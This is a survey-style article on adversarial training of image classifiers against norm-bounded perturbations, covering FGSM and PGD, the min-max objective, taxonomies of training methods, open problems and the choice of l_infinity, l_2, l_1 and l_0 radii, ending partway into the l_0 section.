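# Adversarial training against l_p-norm bounded attacks: how the methods are classified and what remains unsolved

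## Norm-bounded attacks and training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model resistant to inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. During training, an algorithm searches for small changes to each training example that push the model towards a wrong answer, and the model learns to give the right answer on the altered example. Researchers have developed the method mostly on image classifiers, which take an image as a list of pixel values and return one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "truck".

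Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, drew attention to the problem in deep learning. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled a second network trained on entirely different images, so the flaw is not specific to one training run.

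### How large a change may be

An image with d pixel values is a point in d-dimensional space, and a perturbation δ is a list of d numbers that the attacker adds to it. "Small" needs a definition, and the usual ones are the l_p norms. Take the vector (3, −4, 0):

- The l_0 norm counts the entries that are not zero, here 2.
- The l_1 norm adds up the absolute values, here 3 + 4 = 7.
- The l_2 norm is straight-line length, here √(9 + 16) = 5.
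- The l_infinity norm is the largest absolute value, here 4.

For finite p ≥ 1, ‖δ‖_p = (|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p), and the l_infinity norm is the limit as p grows. l_0, which counts the nonzero entries, is not strictly a norm because doubling every entry leaves the count unchanged, but it is still called one.

The attacker may use any δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, where ε is the radius. The perturbed images form a ball around the original. In three dimensions, the l_2 ball is a solid sphere, the l_infinity ball is a cube, and the l_1 ball is an octahedron. An l_0 limit instead lets the attacker change a few pixels by any amount within the pixel range. In every case, each value in the altered image must stay between 0 and 1. The threat model consists of the norm, the radius, and what the attacker is assumed to know about the model. Unless stated otherwise, the attackers in this section have white-box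 access, meaning they know the model's weights and can compute its gradients.

None of these norms matches human perception well, as Zhao (2026) points out for l_2 and l_infinity in *From Approximation to Emergence*. They are useful because they make the threat explicit. Radii in different norms are not comparable. For example, each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. A perturbation that moves every value by ε has l_infinity norm ε and l_2 norm √3072 × ε, about 55ε.

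### The best single step

A classifier's loss L is a number that measures how wrong its output is; the usual choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The attacker wants to raise it. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, that is, the list of rates at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. For a small perturbation the loss is roughly linear:

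L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g·δ = g_1δ_1 + … + g_dδ_d

So the attacker's problem reduces to maximizing g·δ inside the ball. By Hölder's inequality, g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. Since ‖δ‖_p is at most ε, the gain is at most ε‖g‖_q. The l_q norm is the dual of the l_p norm. The l_1 and l_infinity norms are duals of each other, and l_2 is its own dual.

The attacker can always reach this ceiling. Under l_infinity each pixel has its own allowance of ε, so the best move is to spend it all, on every pixel, in the direction that raises the loss. Under l_1 the pixels share one allowance, and the whole of it should go to the pixel with the steepest gradient. Under l_2 the best perturbation points along the gradient itself. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, give one formula for all these cases. In the version that raises the loss, it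 sets each entry to

δ_i = ε × sign(g_i) × |g_i|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1)

(For l_1 the formula applies as a limit.) With the gradient g = (3, −4, 0), the three balls give three different attacks:

| Ball | Best perturbation | Gain in the linearised loss |
|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | (ε, −ε, 0) | 3ε + 4ε = 7ε |
| l_2 | (0.6ε, −0.8ε, 0) | 1.8ε + 3.2ε = 5ε |
| l_1 | (0, −ε, 0) | 4ε |

The third pixel has a gradient of zero, so under l_infinity any change to it within the allowance would do equally well.

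The l_infinity gain is a sum over all pixels, which is why high-dimensional inputs are so vulnerable. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) based their explanation of adversarial examples on this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a linear model has n weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who changes each input coordinate by ε can shift the score by εmn. This shift grows with n even though no coordinate changes by more than ε. They tested the attack on a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s, for which the linear calculation is exact. At ε = 0.25, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

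Deep networks are only roughly linear. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* treats them as linear enough for its argument to hold, and the success of one-step attacks partly supports this. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found that the original image and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions of the network, and that the network was more non-linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The single step, which is optimal for the linear approximation, may therefore be a poor choice for the actual loss.

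### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the l_infinity row of the table turned into an algorithm. It computes the gradient once, takes the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by ε:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's weights and y for the correct label. The attack requires one forward and one backward pass through the network.

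Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. The word "descent" comes from minimisation, but here the steps increase the loss. PGD attacks an image x as follows.

1. Draw a random point x_0 from the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient g_t of the loss at the current point x_t, and take a step of size α in the best direction for the norm. For l_infinity that means adding α × sign(g_t), and for l_2 it means adding α × g_t/‖g_t‖_2.
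3. Project the result back into the ball. For l_infinity, clip each pixel to the range from x_i − ε to x_i + ε. For l_2, if the total perturbation is longer than ε, shrink it to length ε. Then clip the pixels to the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of steps K.

The step size must be large enough for K steps to cross a good part of the ball, and small enough for the path to follow the curve of the loss. In the best-known CIFAR-10 setting, ε is 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, α is 2 and K is 7. Four steps are enough to reach the edge of the ball from the original image, leaving three to move along it. The random start lets repeated runs explore different parts of the ball. An earlier attack, the basic iterative method, used the same small clipped steps but always began at x.

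### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack at a given norm and radius. The definition includes the attack because an attack can fail to find a perturbation that causes an error. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of images for which no perturbation in the ball causes an error. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, since the ball includes the zero perturbation.

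*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduces a public leaderboard of the same name that scores published models with AutoAttack and accepts results from stronger attacks by outside researchers.

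### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the average:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation, in brackets, is the problem of attacking a given network, and the outer minimisation is the problem of training one. If the maximum loss for an image is small, no allowed perturbation can make the network confidently misclassify it. This guarantee requires the true maximum, which nobody can compute for a network of useful size by following gradients.

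PGD adversarial training uses the PGD result in place of the exact inner maximum. For each update, the trainer draws a small batch of labeled images and, with the weights held fixed, runs PGD for K steps on each image to produce a perturbed copy. The trainer then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the perturbed copies and their original labels, and takes one ordinary descent step. The trainer discards the perturbed copies after each update because the next update needs copies made against the new weights. With K = 7, each update takes eight forward-and-backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

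The best perturbation changes when the weights change, but the training update treats it as a constant. Danskin's theorem justifies this under certain conditions. If the perturbation is a true maximiser of the inner problem, the gradient with that perturbation held fixed gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Neural networks violate the conditions in two ways, because their loss has points where it is not differentiable and PGD finds local maxima. The non-differentiable points matter little, since they form a set of measure zero. The usual reply about local maxima is that each one is the global maximum of some smaller region, so the update at least makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. This guarantee is weaker than the theorem's, and the support for the method comes mainly from experiments.

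### From the first attacks to PGD training

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial examples. They generated the examples with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for a chosen wrong label. They mixed a constantly refreshed pool of these examples into the training set. On MNIST, a small network's test error on clean images fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone. The error improved only when they perturbed the outputs of the network's layers. L-BFGS was also too slow to run at every update of a larger model.

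FGSM made adversarial examples fast enough to compute during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean loss and FGSM loss, which reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST. As a control, they trained networks on inputs with random noise of the same maximum size, and these still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the type of noise. Random noise mostly cancels out when it is multiplied by the weights and summed, so it produces few hard training examples.

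Two papers in 2015 gave adversarial training its general min-max form. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) stated the objective for an arbitrary norm, derived the best linearised perturbation for l_1, l_2 and l_infinity, and proved a result much like Danskin's. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) reached the same objective from robust optimisation, which looks for solutions that hold up under the worst error in the data. Their algorithm alternates one ascent step on the image with one descent step on the weights. Both groups still solved the inner problem with a linear approximation.

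That shortcut gave almost no protection against multi-step attacks at scale. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on one-step attacks using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Against one-step attacks at ε = 8 (again out of 255), the network scored 74.5%, compared with 27.2% for an ordinary network. Against an iterative version of the same attack, it scored 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for the ordinary network. They also saw no benefit from training on iterative examples, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

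Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, got iterative training to work, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 results, for l_infinity attacks with ε = 8, cover two versions of the same network, one with layers ten times as wide as the other:

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
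| Narrow, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Both FGSM-trained networks in the table are more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, although true robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Their accuracy falls to zero under PGD. Kurakin and colleagues had already observed the higher accuracy on attacked images and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to build its perturbation in a simple, predictable way, so a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

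Label leaking is probably not the full explanation. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) points out that a network can minimise the one-step objective either by becoming robust, so that no nearby image has a high loss, or by changing so that a single gradient step no longer leads to the high-loss images that remain. The evidence for the second is that FGSM examples made from such a network are easy even for undefended networks to classify. If the trained network had only memorised a pattern, its FGSM examples should still have fooled the others. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that FGSM and PGD raise the loss by similar amounts early in training. Later the loss surface bends sharply close to the data points, so the linear approximation becomes unreliable and a large gap opens between the two attacks. This is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients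 become less useful to an attacker without the model becoming robust. At small radii, the loss can be close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find nearly the same examples, and one-step training is then reasonable.

### What the inner search finds

Replacing one step with seven helps only if PGD comes near the true maximum, and there was little reason to expect that for a function this irregular. Mądry and colleagues checked by restarting PGD from random points in the ball around the same image. They used 100,000 restarts for five images from each of the two datasets. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and PGD-trained networks, and were much lower on the PGD-trained ones.

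The maxima were nevertheless distinct. The distances between them were close to those between random points in the ball, and the angles between them were near 90 degrees. Along the line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its level at a random point. The ball therefore contains many separate maxima with similar loss, and a search that reaches any one of them does about as well as a search that reaches another. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks.

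They conceded that restarts cannot rule out an isolated, much higher peak. Their MNIST results also show that small differences between peaks of "about the same height" can affect accuracy. A 40-step attack with one start left accuracy at 93.2%, and twenty starts lowered it to 90.4%. For an image close to the decision boundary, a slightly higher peak is enough to change the predicted label.

Network capacity, roughly the network's size, affected the results of PGD training. Very small MNIST networks trained with PGD predicted the same class for every image, although the same networks learned the task well from ordinary examples. Larger networks reached a lower adversarial training loss. One proposed explanation is that a simple boundary may separate the data points, but keeping a whole ball around each point on the correct side takes a more complicated one. On CIFAR-10, widening the network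 under PGD training raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but robust accuracy against 20-step PGD by only 2.1.

The conjecture has held up fairly well. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on models from Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. By comparison, 13 of the 49 deterministic models in that evaluation lost more than ten points. The most effective single attack on the MNIST model was a random search that uses no gradients, which the conjecture did not cover. But even by the original figures, PGD training lowered the wide CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by about eight points, and the trained network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

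## How adversarial training methods are classified

Researchers have proposed many changes to PGD training. Several surveys sort these changes into groups, each by a different criterion: how a method handles the inner maximisation, what the method is for, or which part of the training program it alters.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and penalties

In *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, Silva and Najafirad (2020) divide defences against adversarial examples into those that hide the model's gradients, those that detect suspicious inputs, and those that change the training problem. They call the third group robust optimisation and split it into adversarial training, certified defences and regularisation.

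Adversarial training and certified defences differ in how they approximate the inner maximum. An attack finds one allowed perturbation, and the loss there can't exceed the true maximum. A certified defence calculates a number that the true maximum can't exceed, or occasionally the maximum itself:

loss at the attack's perturbation ≤ true maximum ≤ certified upper bound

Adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the maximum loss within the ball, so the true maximum can be much larger. Certified training instead minimizes an upper bound, which the true maximum cannot exceed. For a picture of a cat, the certificate proves that the score for "truck" stays below the score for "cat" at every point in the ball, and likewise for every other wrong class. Exact calculations are slow, so large networks need looser bounds. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes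 the same distinction, between "empirical" and "certified" defences.

Regularisation fits awkwardly beside these two. It adds a penalty to the loss so that small changes in the input have little effect on the output, and some adversarial training does the same thing under another name. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Robust Adversarial Training in Pattern Recognition*, give the derivation, following earlier work by Lyu and colleagues. For a linearised loss, the inner maximum is the clean loss plus ε times the dual norm of the input gradient g, so the min-max objective becomes

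minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖_q

To first order, one-step adversarial training is equivalent to adding a penalty on the input gradient to the loss. For a linear model with absolute error as its loss, this penalty is the l_1 norm of the weights under l_infinity attacks and the l_2 norm under l_2 attacks, both of which are common in statistics. The equivalence fails where the loss is curved within the ball of allowed perturbations, and FGSM training fails there too.

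### Grouping by idea, by ingredient and by aim

Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, look only at adversarial training and use seven groups:

- Adversarial regularisation adds terms to the loss. TRADES penalises the difference between the model's outputs on the clean and the attacked image. MART puts more weight on images that the model gets wrong.
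- Curriculum methods control how strong the attack is over the course of training. Friendly adversarial training, which they also place here, stops PGD soon after the image crosses the decision boundary.
- Ensemble methods generate attacks against several models.
- Adaptive-radius methods, such as instance-adaptive adversarial training, give each image its own ε.
- Semi-supervised and unsupervised methods learn partly from images without labels.
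- Efficient methods cut the cost. Fast adversarial training takes one step from a random start. GradAlign adds a penalty that keeps the input gradients at nearby points pointing the same way.
- Other variants include methods that perturb the labels too, or replace parts of the network.

Bai and colleagues describe these groups as different understandings of adversarial training, and the groups overlap a good deal. GradAlign is classed as an efficient method, although it adds a regulariser. The survey notes that curriculum methods also save time, because weak attacks need fewer steps. Several semi-supervised methods borrow the TRADES idea of splitting the loss, using labeled images to teach the classes and unlabeled ones to teach stability. The survey also tabulates a robust accuracy for each method, but the attacks used to measure it range from a single FGSM step to 1,000 PGD steps. *Robust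 Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) recounts that AutoAttack later lowered the published scores of 48 out of 49 defences.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, begin with a general algorithm instead. The trainer enlarges or augments the dataset. For each image, the trainer picks a starting perturbation and runs an attack, possibly with an altered label and possibly against a different model from the one in training. The trainer then computes a loss on the attacked image, again with the option of altering the label, and updates the weights with some optimiser and learning rate. Each step is a slot that a new method can fill differently. They sort the slots into three branches:

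- Data enhancement covers extra images, ordinary augmentation such as cropping or mixing images, and the attack itself.
- Network design covers the architecture and its components.
- Training configurations cover the loss, labels, weights, optimiser and learning rate.

PGD and extra photographs are in the same branch because both determine what inputs the model learns from. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) likewise treats adversarial examples and generated images as two kinds of artificial training sample.

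A third approach classifies methods by aim. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) arranges defences by stage in a model's life, from preparation before training to use, and puts adversarial training in the training stage. It divides adversarial training into methods that improve robustness to attacks not seen in training and methods that reduce the computation training requires. It puts the choice of architecture in the stage before training, so most of Zhao and colleagues' network-design branch falls outside its adversarial training category.

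Two newer surveys use different classifications. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also sort attacks and defences by stage. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses eight groups, including training-based, architecture-based, optimisation-based and hybrid defences.

Different papers can therefore put the same method in different categories. Bai and colleagues classify friendly adversarial training as a curriculum method, Zhao and colleagues as data enhancement, and Wu and colleagues as a way to improve robust generalisation. DAJAT, a 2022 method, combines simple and complex image augmentations and uses separate batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network. Wu and colleagues discuss it under data and Zhao and colleagues under network components, while *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters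 for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) counts it as an algorithmic method rather than an architectural one. Each placement is defensible because DAJAT changes several things at once.

### A classification by the trainer's choices

Anyone who trains a robust model has to fill every slot, whichever one a paper presents as new. It is therefore more useful to classify the choices than the methods. A slightly more general version of the min-max objective has room for most of them:

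minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ w × the maximum over δ in B of L(θ, x, x + δ, y) ] + R(θ)

Here B is the set of allowed perturbations, w is the weight of the example, and R is any further restraint on the model. The loss may now depend on both the clean image and the attacked one. Designing a method involves eight choices.

1. The norm and radius fix the shape and size of B.
2. The source and strength of the attack determine how well the trainer approximates the maximum. They include the model under attack, the starting point and the number of steps.
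3. The loss L determines what counts as a bad output. Some methods use one loss to find the perturbation and another to update the weights.
4. The treatment of single examples covers w, and any radius or number of steps that differs between images.
5. Regularisation covers R and other ways of restraining the model. Adversarial weight perturbation, for example, perturbs the weights during training as well as the images.
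6. The data and model are the images that enter the average and the network that θ describes.
7. The number of norms decides whether B is one ball or a union of several. Multi steepest descent, from Maini and colleagues (2020), tries a step in each norm and keeps the one that gives the highest loss.
8. If the trainer wants a guarantee, an upper bound replaces the attack. Interval bound propagation obtains one by passing a range of possible values for every pixel through the network, layer by layer.

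The table describes twelve methods in these terms. A blank cell means the method uses the choice in the top row or does not specify one.

| Method | Norm and radius | Attack | Loss | Single examples | Regularisation | Data and model | Norms | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | Usually l_infinity, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | PGD on the current model | Cross-entropy on attacked images | All alike | None added | Original training set | 1 | No |
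| Ensemble adversarial training | | One step, on the current model and fixed others | Mix of clean and attacked images | | | | | |
| Fast adversarial training | | One step from a random start | | | | | | |
| GradAlign | | One step | | | Aligns nearby input gradients | | | |
| TRADES | | PGD that drives clean and attacked outputs apart | Clean cross-entropy plus the gap between outputs | | | | | |
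| MART | | | Adds a gap between outputs | More weight on misclassified images | | | | |
| Friendly adversarial training | | PGD that stops soon after an error | | Number of steps varies | | | | |
| Instance-adaptive adversarial training | Radius varies | | | Own radius for each image | | | | |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | | | | | Perturbs the weights too | | | |
| Multi steepest descent | One radius for each norm | PGD that picks a norm at each step | | | | | 3 | |
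| Interval bound propagation | | None; computes bounds instead | Clean loss plus an upper bound on the attacked loss | | | | | Yes, where the bound is tight enough |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | l_infinity, 8/255; separate models for l_2 | PGD, 10 steps | TRADES | | Averages the weights over training | Adds generated images; wide residual networks | | |

The last row describes *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, by Wang and colleagues (2023). Earlier work had already enlarged the training set using a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Wang and colleagues' contribution was to generate the extra images with a better diffusion model, so Zhao and colleagues list the paper under extra data.

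Wang and colleagues trained their main CIFAR-10 models against l_infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 and other models against l_2 perturbations, so each model was trained for one norm. For the attack, they ran ten steps of PGD against the current weights. They used the TRADES loss, so the attack searches for the perturbed image whose output differs most from that of the clean image, and the update balances that difference against clean accuracy. Every image gets the same perturbation radius, number of attack steps and weight in the loss. For regularisation, they kept a running average of the network's weights and tested the averaged model. They trained wide residual networks, a standard image architecture, on the original images plus millions of generated ones. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which does not guarantee robustness.

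Only the data cell was new in 2023. The other ingredients came from earlier papers, and the final score depends on all of them, so measuring what the better images contributed requires changing only the data cell. The same applies to any row with several entries. Trainers can also combine rows. For example, a method that used one-step attacks, the GradAlign penalty and generated images would be efficient, regularised and data-augmented at once.

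### Open problems in the surveys

Bai and colleagues name three open problems. The inner maximisation is non-convex, so PGD training does not certify robustness. Overfitting is more severe in adversarial training than in ordinary training, and the usual remedies help little. Finally, they call for methods beyond adversarial training, partly because many reported improvements are due in large part to basic settings such as the training schedule and when to stop. The published version of the survey adds work on adversarial training for text, graphs, audio and reinforcement learning.

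They also discuss three ways in which trained models generalise poorly:

- On clean data, accuracy falls. Some researchers argue that robustness and accuracy conflict by nature. Others reply that images from different classes in standard datasets usually lie more than 2ε apart. The balls around them then don't overlap, and a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist.
- On attacked test images, accuracy is far lower than on attacked training images. Qian and colleagues give an example with 92% on the training set and 53% on the test set.
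- Against unseen attacks, such as a different norm or a larger radius, the protection may fail.

Zhao and colleagues list four challenges: catastrophic overfitting, fairness, the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and training time. Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden collapse of robustness, mostly in training with one-step attacks, and is distinct from the gradual overfitting that concerns Bai and colleagues. In Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison at a radius of about 8/255, fast adversarial training reached 37.67% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 0% at its last. Fairness is a problem because some classes end up much less robust than others, and because attacks push images towards some wrong classes more than others. Bai and colleagues estimate that methods like PGD training take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

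Qian and colleagues add that there is no generally accepted theory of why adversarial examples exist, and that how to measure robustness is also a research problem. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, from July 2026, still lists generalisation and the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as limitations.

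## Choosing the norm and the radius

Adversarial training starts with the choice of a norm and a radius, which together define the set of perturbed images that the model must classify correctly. On CIFAR-10, most researchers use 8/255 for l_infinity, 0.5 for l_2 and 12 for l_1. On ImageNet, they use 4/255 for l_infinity but agree less on the other norms. Radii of 2 for l_2 and 75 for l_1 are common, but *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) uses 3 and 40. There is no standard radius for l_0.

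### Where the standard radii come from

The usual norm and radius come more from convention than from measurements of human vision. Goodfellow and colleagues chose l_infinity because digital devices round pixel values, so changes below the rounding step disappear. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", since people also notice how many pixels have changed. Rounding can't justify the usual radius of 8/255, because ordinary image files store each value in steps of 1/255, and a change of eight steps doesn't disappear. Mądry and colleagues used this radius on CIFAR-10, and keeping it makes new results comparable with old ones.

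The l_1 radius has a similar history. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) took 12 from Maini and colleagues' 2020 work on several norms, and treated 0.5 for l_2 and 8/255 for l_inf as already standard. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) looked for an l_2 radius at which changes stay invisible. They found none in the literature and chose 6 by experiment, which is twelve times today's standard.

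The choice of radius affects which methods rank highest. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by robust accuracy at a range of l_2 radii, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. At the standard radius of 0.5, a model from Wang and colleagues has about 70% robust accuracy, compared with about 59% for a multi-norm model from Maini and colleagues, but the multi-norm model does better at larger radii. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places as the l_infinity radius varied.

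### What fits inside each ball

An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 reaches a corner of the l_infinity ball. The perturbation has l_2 length √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the l_2 radius. Its l_1 length is 3072 × 8/255, or about 96, which is eight times the l_1 radius.

An attacker with an l_2 budget of 0.5 can move each value by only 2.3/255 if the change is spread evenly. If the change is concentrated on one value, the attacker can move it by 127.5/255, which is half the range from black to white and sixteen times the l_infinity limit. So the l_2 and l_infinity balls each contain images that the other excludes. An attacker who had to respect both limits could move at most 254 values by the full 8/255.

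| CIFAR-10 ball | Change per value if spread evenly | Largest change to one value | Greatest l_2 length | Greatest l_1 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| l_2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 127.5/255 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| l_1, 12 | 1/255 | 255/255 | 3.46 | 12 |

The l_1 row accounts for the pixel range. No value can change by more than 1, so the most concentrated l_1 attack changes twelve values from one end of the range to the other and has an l_2 length of √12. None of the three balls contains another.

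ImageNet models usually take 224 × 224 colour images, which have 150,528 values. An l_1 budget of 75 spread evenly over all of them would change each by about 0.13/255, and saving the image as an ordinary file would round the whole perturbation away. An l_1 attack that survives saving must change each value it alters by at least 1/255, so it can alter at most 19,125 values, or about one in eight. An l_infinity attack with a radius of 4/255 can change every value by that much, for an l_1 length of about 2,360.

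A model trained on one ball may gain some robustness in another, but nothing in the geometry guarantees it.

### Training against l_infinity and l_2 attacks

Switching between l_infinity and l_2 changes only PGD's step and projection, and both versions finish by clipping the image to the valid pixel range. For l_infinity, this gives the nearest allowed image, because the radius and the pixel range both limit each value separately. For l_2, shrinking the perturbation to fit the radius and then clipping gives an allowed image, but not always the nearest one. The difference is small at an l_2 radius of 0.5, since few perturbations push pixels far outside the valid range, but it matters much more at an l_1 radius of 12.

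### Training against l_1 attacks

The best l_1 step for a linearised loss spends the whole budget on one value. With a budget of 12, that would mean moving it by 12 when its entire range is 1. Croce and Hein point out that the real threat model is the part of the l_1 ball that lies inside the pixel range, and they work out the best step for that set:

1. Sort the values by the size of their gradients.
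2. Take the steepest one and push it to black or white, whichever raises the loss.
3. Do the same with the next, and continue until the changes add up to 12. The last value gets whatever remains.

If pixel values are uniformly random, each push uses half the range on average. A budget of ε therefore allows slightly more than 2ε pushes, or about 25 values on CIFAR-10. The best step is still sparse, but much less sparse than the textbook step.

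Earlier l_1 attacks also wasted part of their budget by moving the image to the nearest point in the l_1 ball and then clipping it to the pixel range. Take an image with only two values, (0.9, 0.2), a radius of 0.5, and a step that tries to add (0.6, 0.4). Projection onto the l_1 ball subtracts 0.25 from both changes, leaving (0.35, 0.15). But the first value can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0.15), and half of the budget is unused. The exact projection handles both limits together and returns (0.1, 0.4), which uses the whole budget. Croce and Hein show that it takes about as long to compute as the two-step version, on the order of d log d operations for d values. In their tests it improved almost every attack they tried.

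Even with the right projection, changing 25 values at a time is slow when an attack has only ten steps. SLIDE, an attack from *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), avoids this by changing a fixed share of the values at each step, those with the largest gradients. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) instead uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which moves part of the way towards the best allowed point and so never leaves the allowed set. SLIDE did better in the 2019 comparison. Croce and Hein's attack, l_1-APGD, begins by changing a fifth of all values, then changes fewer per step based on the sparsity of the best perturbation found so far.

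The choice of attack strongly affects l_1 training. Croce and Hein report that training with standard l_1 PGD at radius 12 failed. They attribute the failure to catastrophic overfitting, to the model learning to resist only perturbations as sparse as those it had seen, or to both. Training with ten steps of l_1-APGD gave the highest l_1 robust accuracy published at the time. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues also worked on making l_1 training stable and computationally efficient. Scionis and colleagues measured 52% robust accuracy at radius 12 for their model, compared with 40% for Maini and colleagues' multi-norm model.

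To test whether successful l_1 attacks need to be sparse, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, capped the change to any single value and left the l_1 budget as it was. They ran three attacks on six ordinary networks, with budgets of 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes) and 20 on ImageNet. In all 18 combinations, a cap of 32/255 or less kept at least 95% of the attack's original success. At the caps they selected, the median attack kept 97%, its largest single change fell by about 80%, and the effective number of values carrying the perturbation nearly tripled.

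The attack has to enforce the cap during its search. On a CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, l_1-APGD succeeded on 92% of images when it enforced the cap throughout, but on only 47% when Shirian and colleagues clipped the finished perturbations. In a few cases, a tighter cap raised the success rate. Restricting the attacker can't make the true worst case worse, so the uncapped attack must have missed perturbations that were available to it.

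Results on adversarially trained models were less consistent. On two l_infinity-trained networks, l_1-APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap, including the loosest, 64/255. These networks may have learned to withstand small changes everywhere, so that an l_1 attacker gains most from large changes in a few places. However, SLIDE kept 95% of its success on the same networks under caps of 64/255 and 4/255, so part of the effect comes from the attack. The budgets in the main comparison are also well below the usual 12. Still, the l_1 ball contains harmful perturbations of many shapes, and a training attack that always produces the same sparsity will miss some of them. This fits Croce and Hein's account of why standard l_1 PGD failed.

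### Training against l_0 attacks

Most of the difficulty in an l_0 attack is in choosing which pixels to change. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to pick ten of them. (Some papers count a pixel once, and others count its three colour values separately, so their limits are not directly comparable.)

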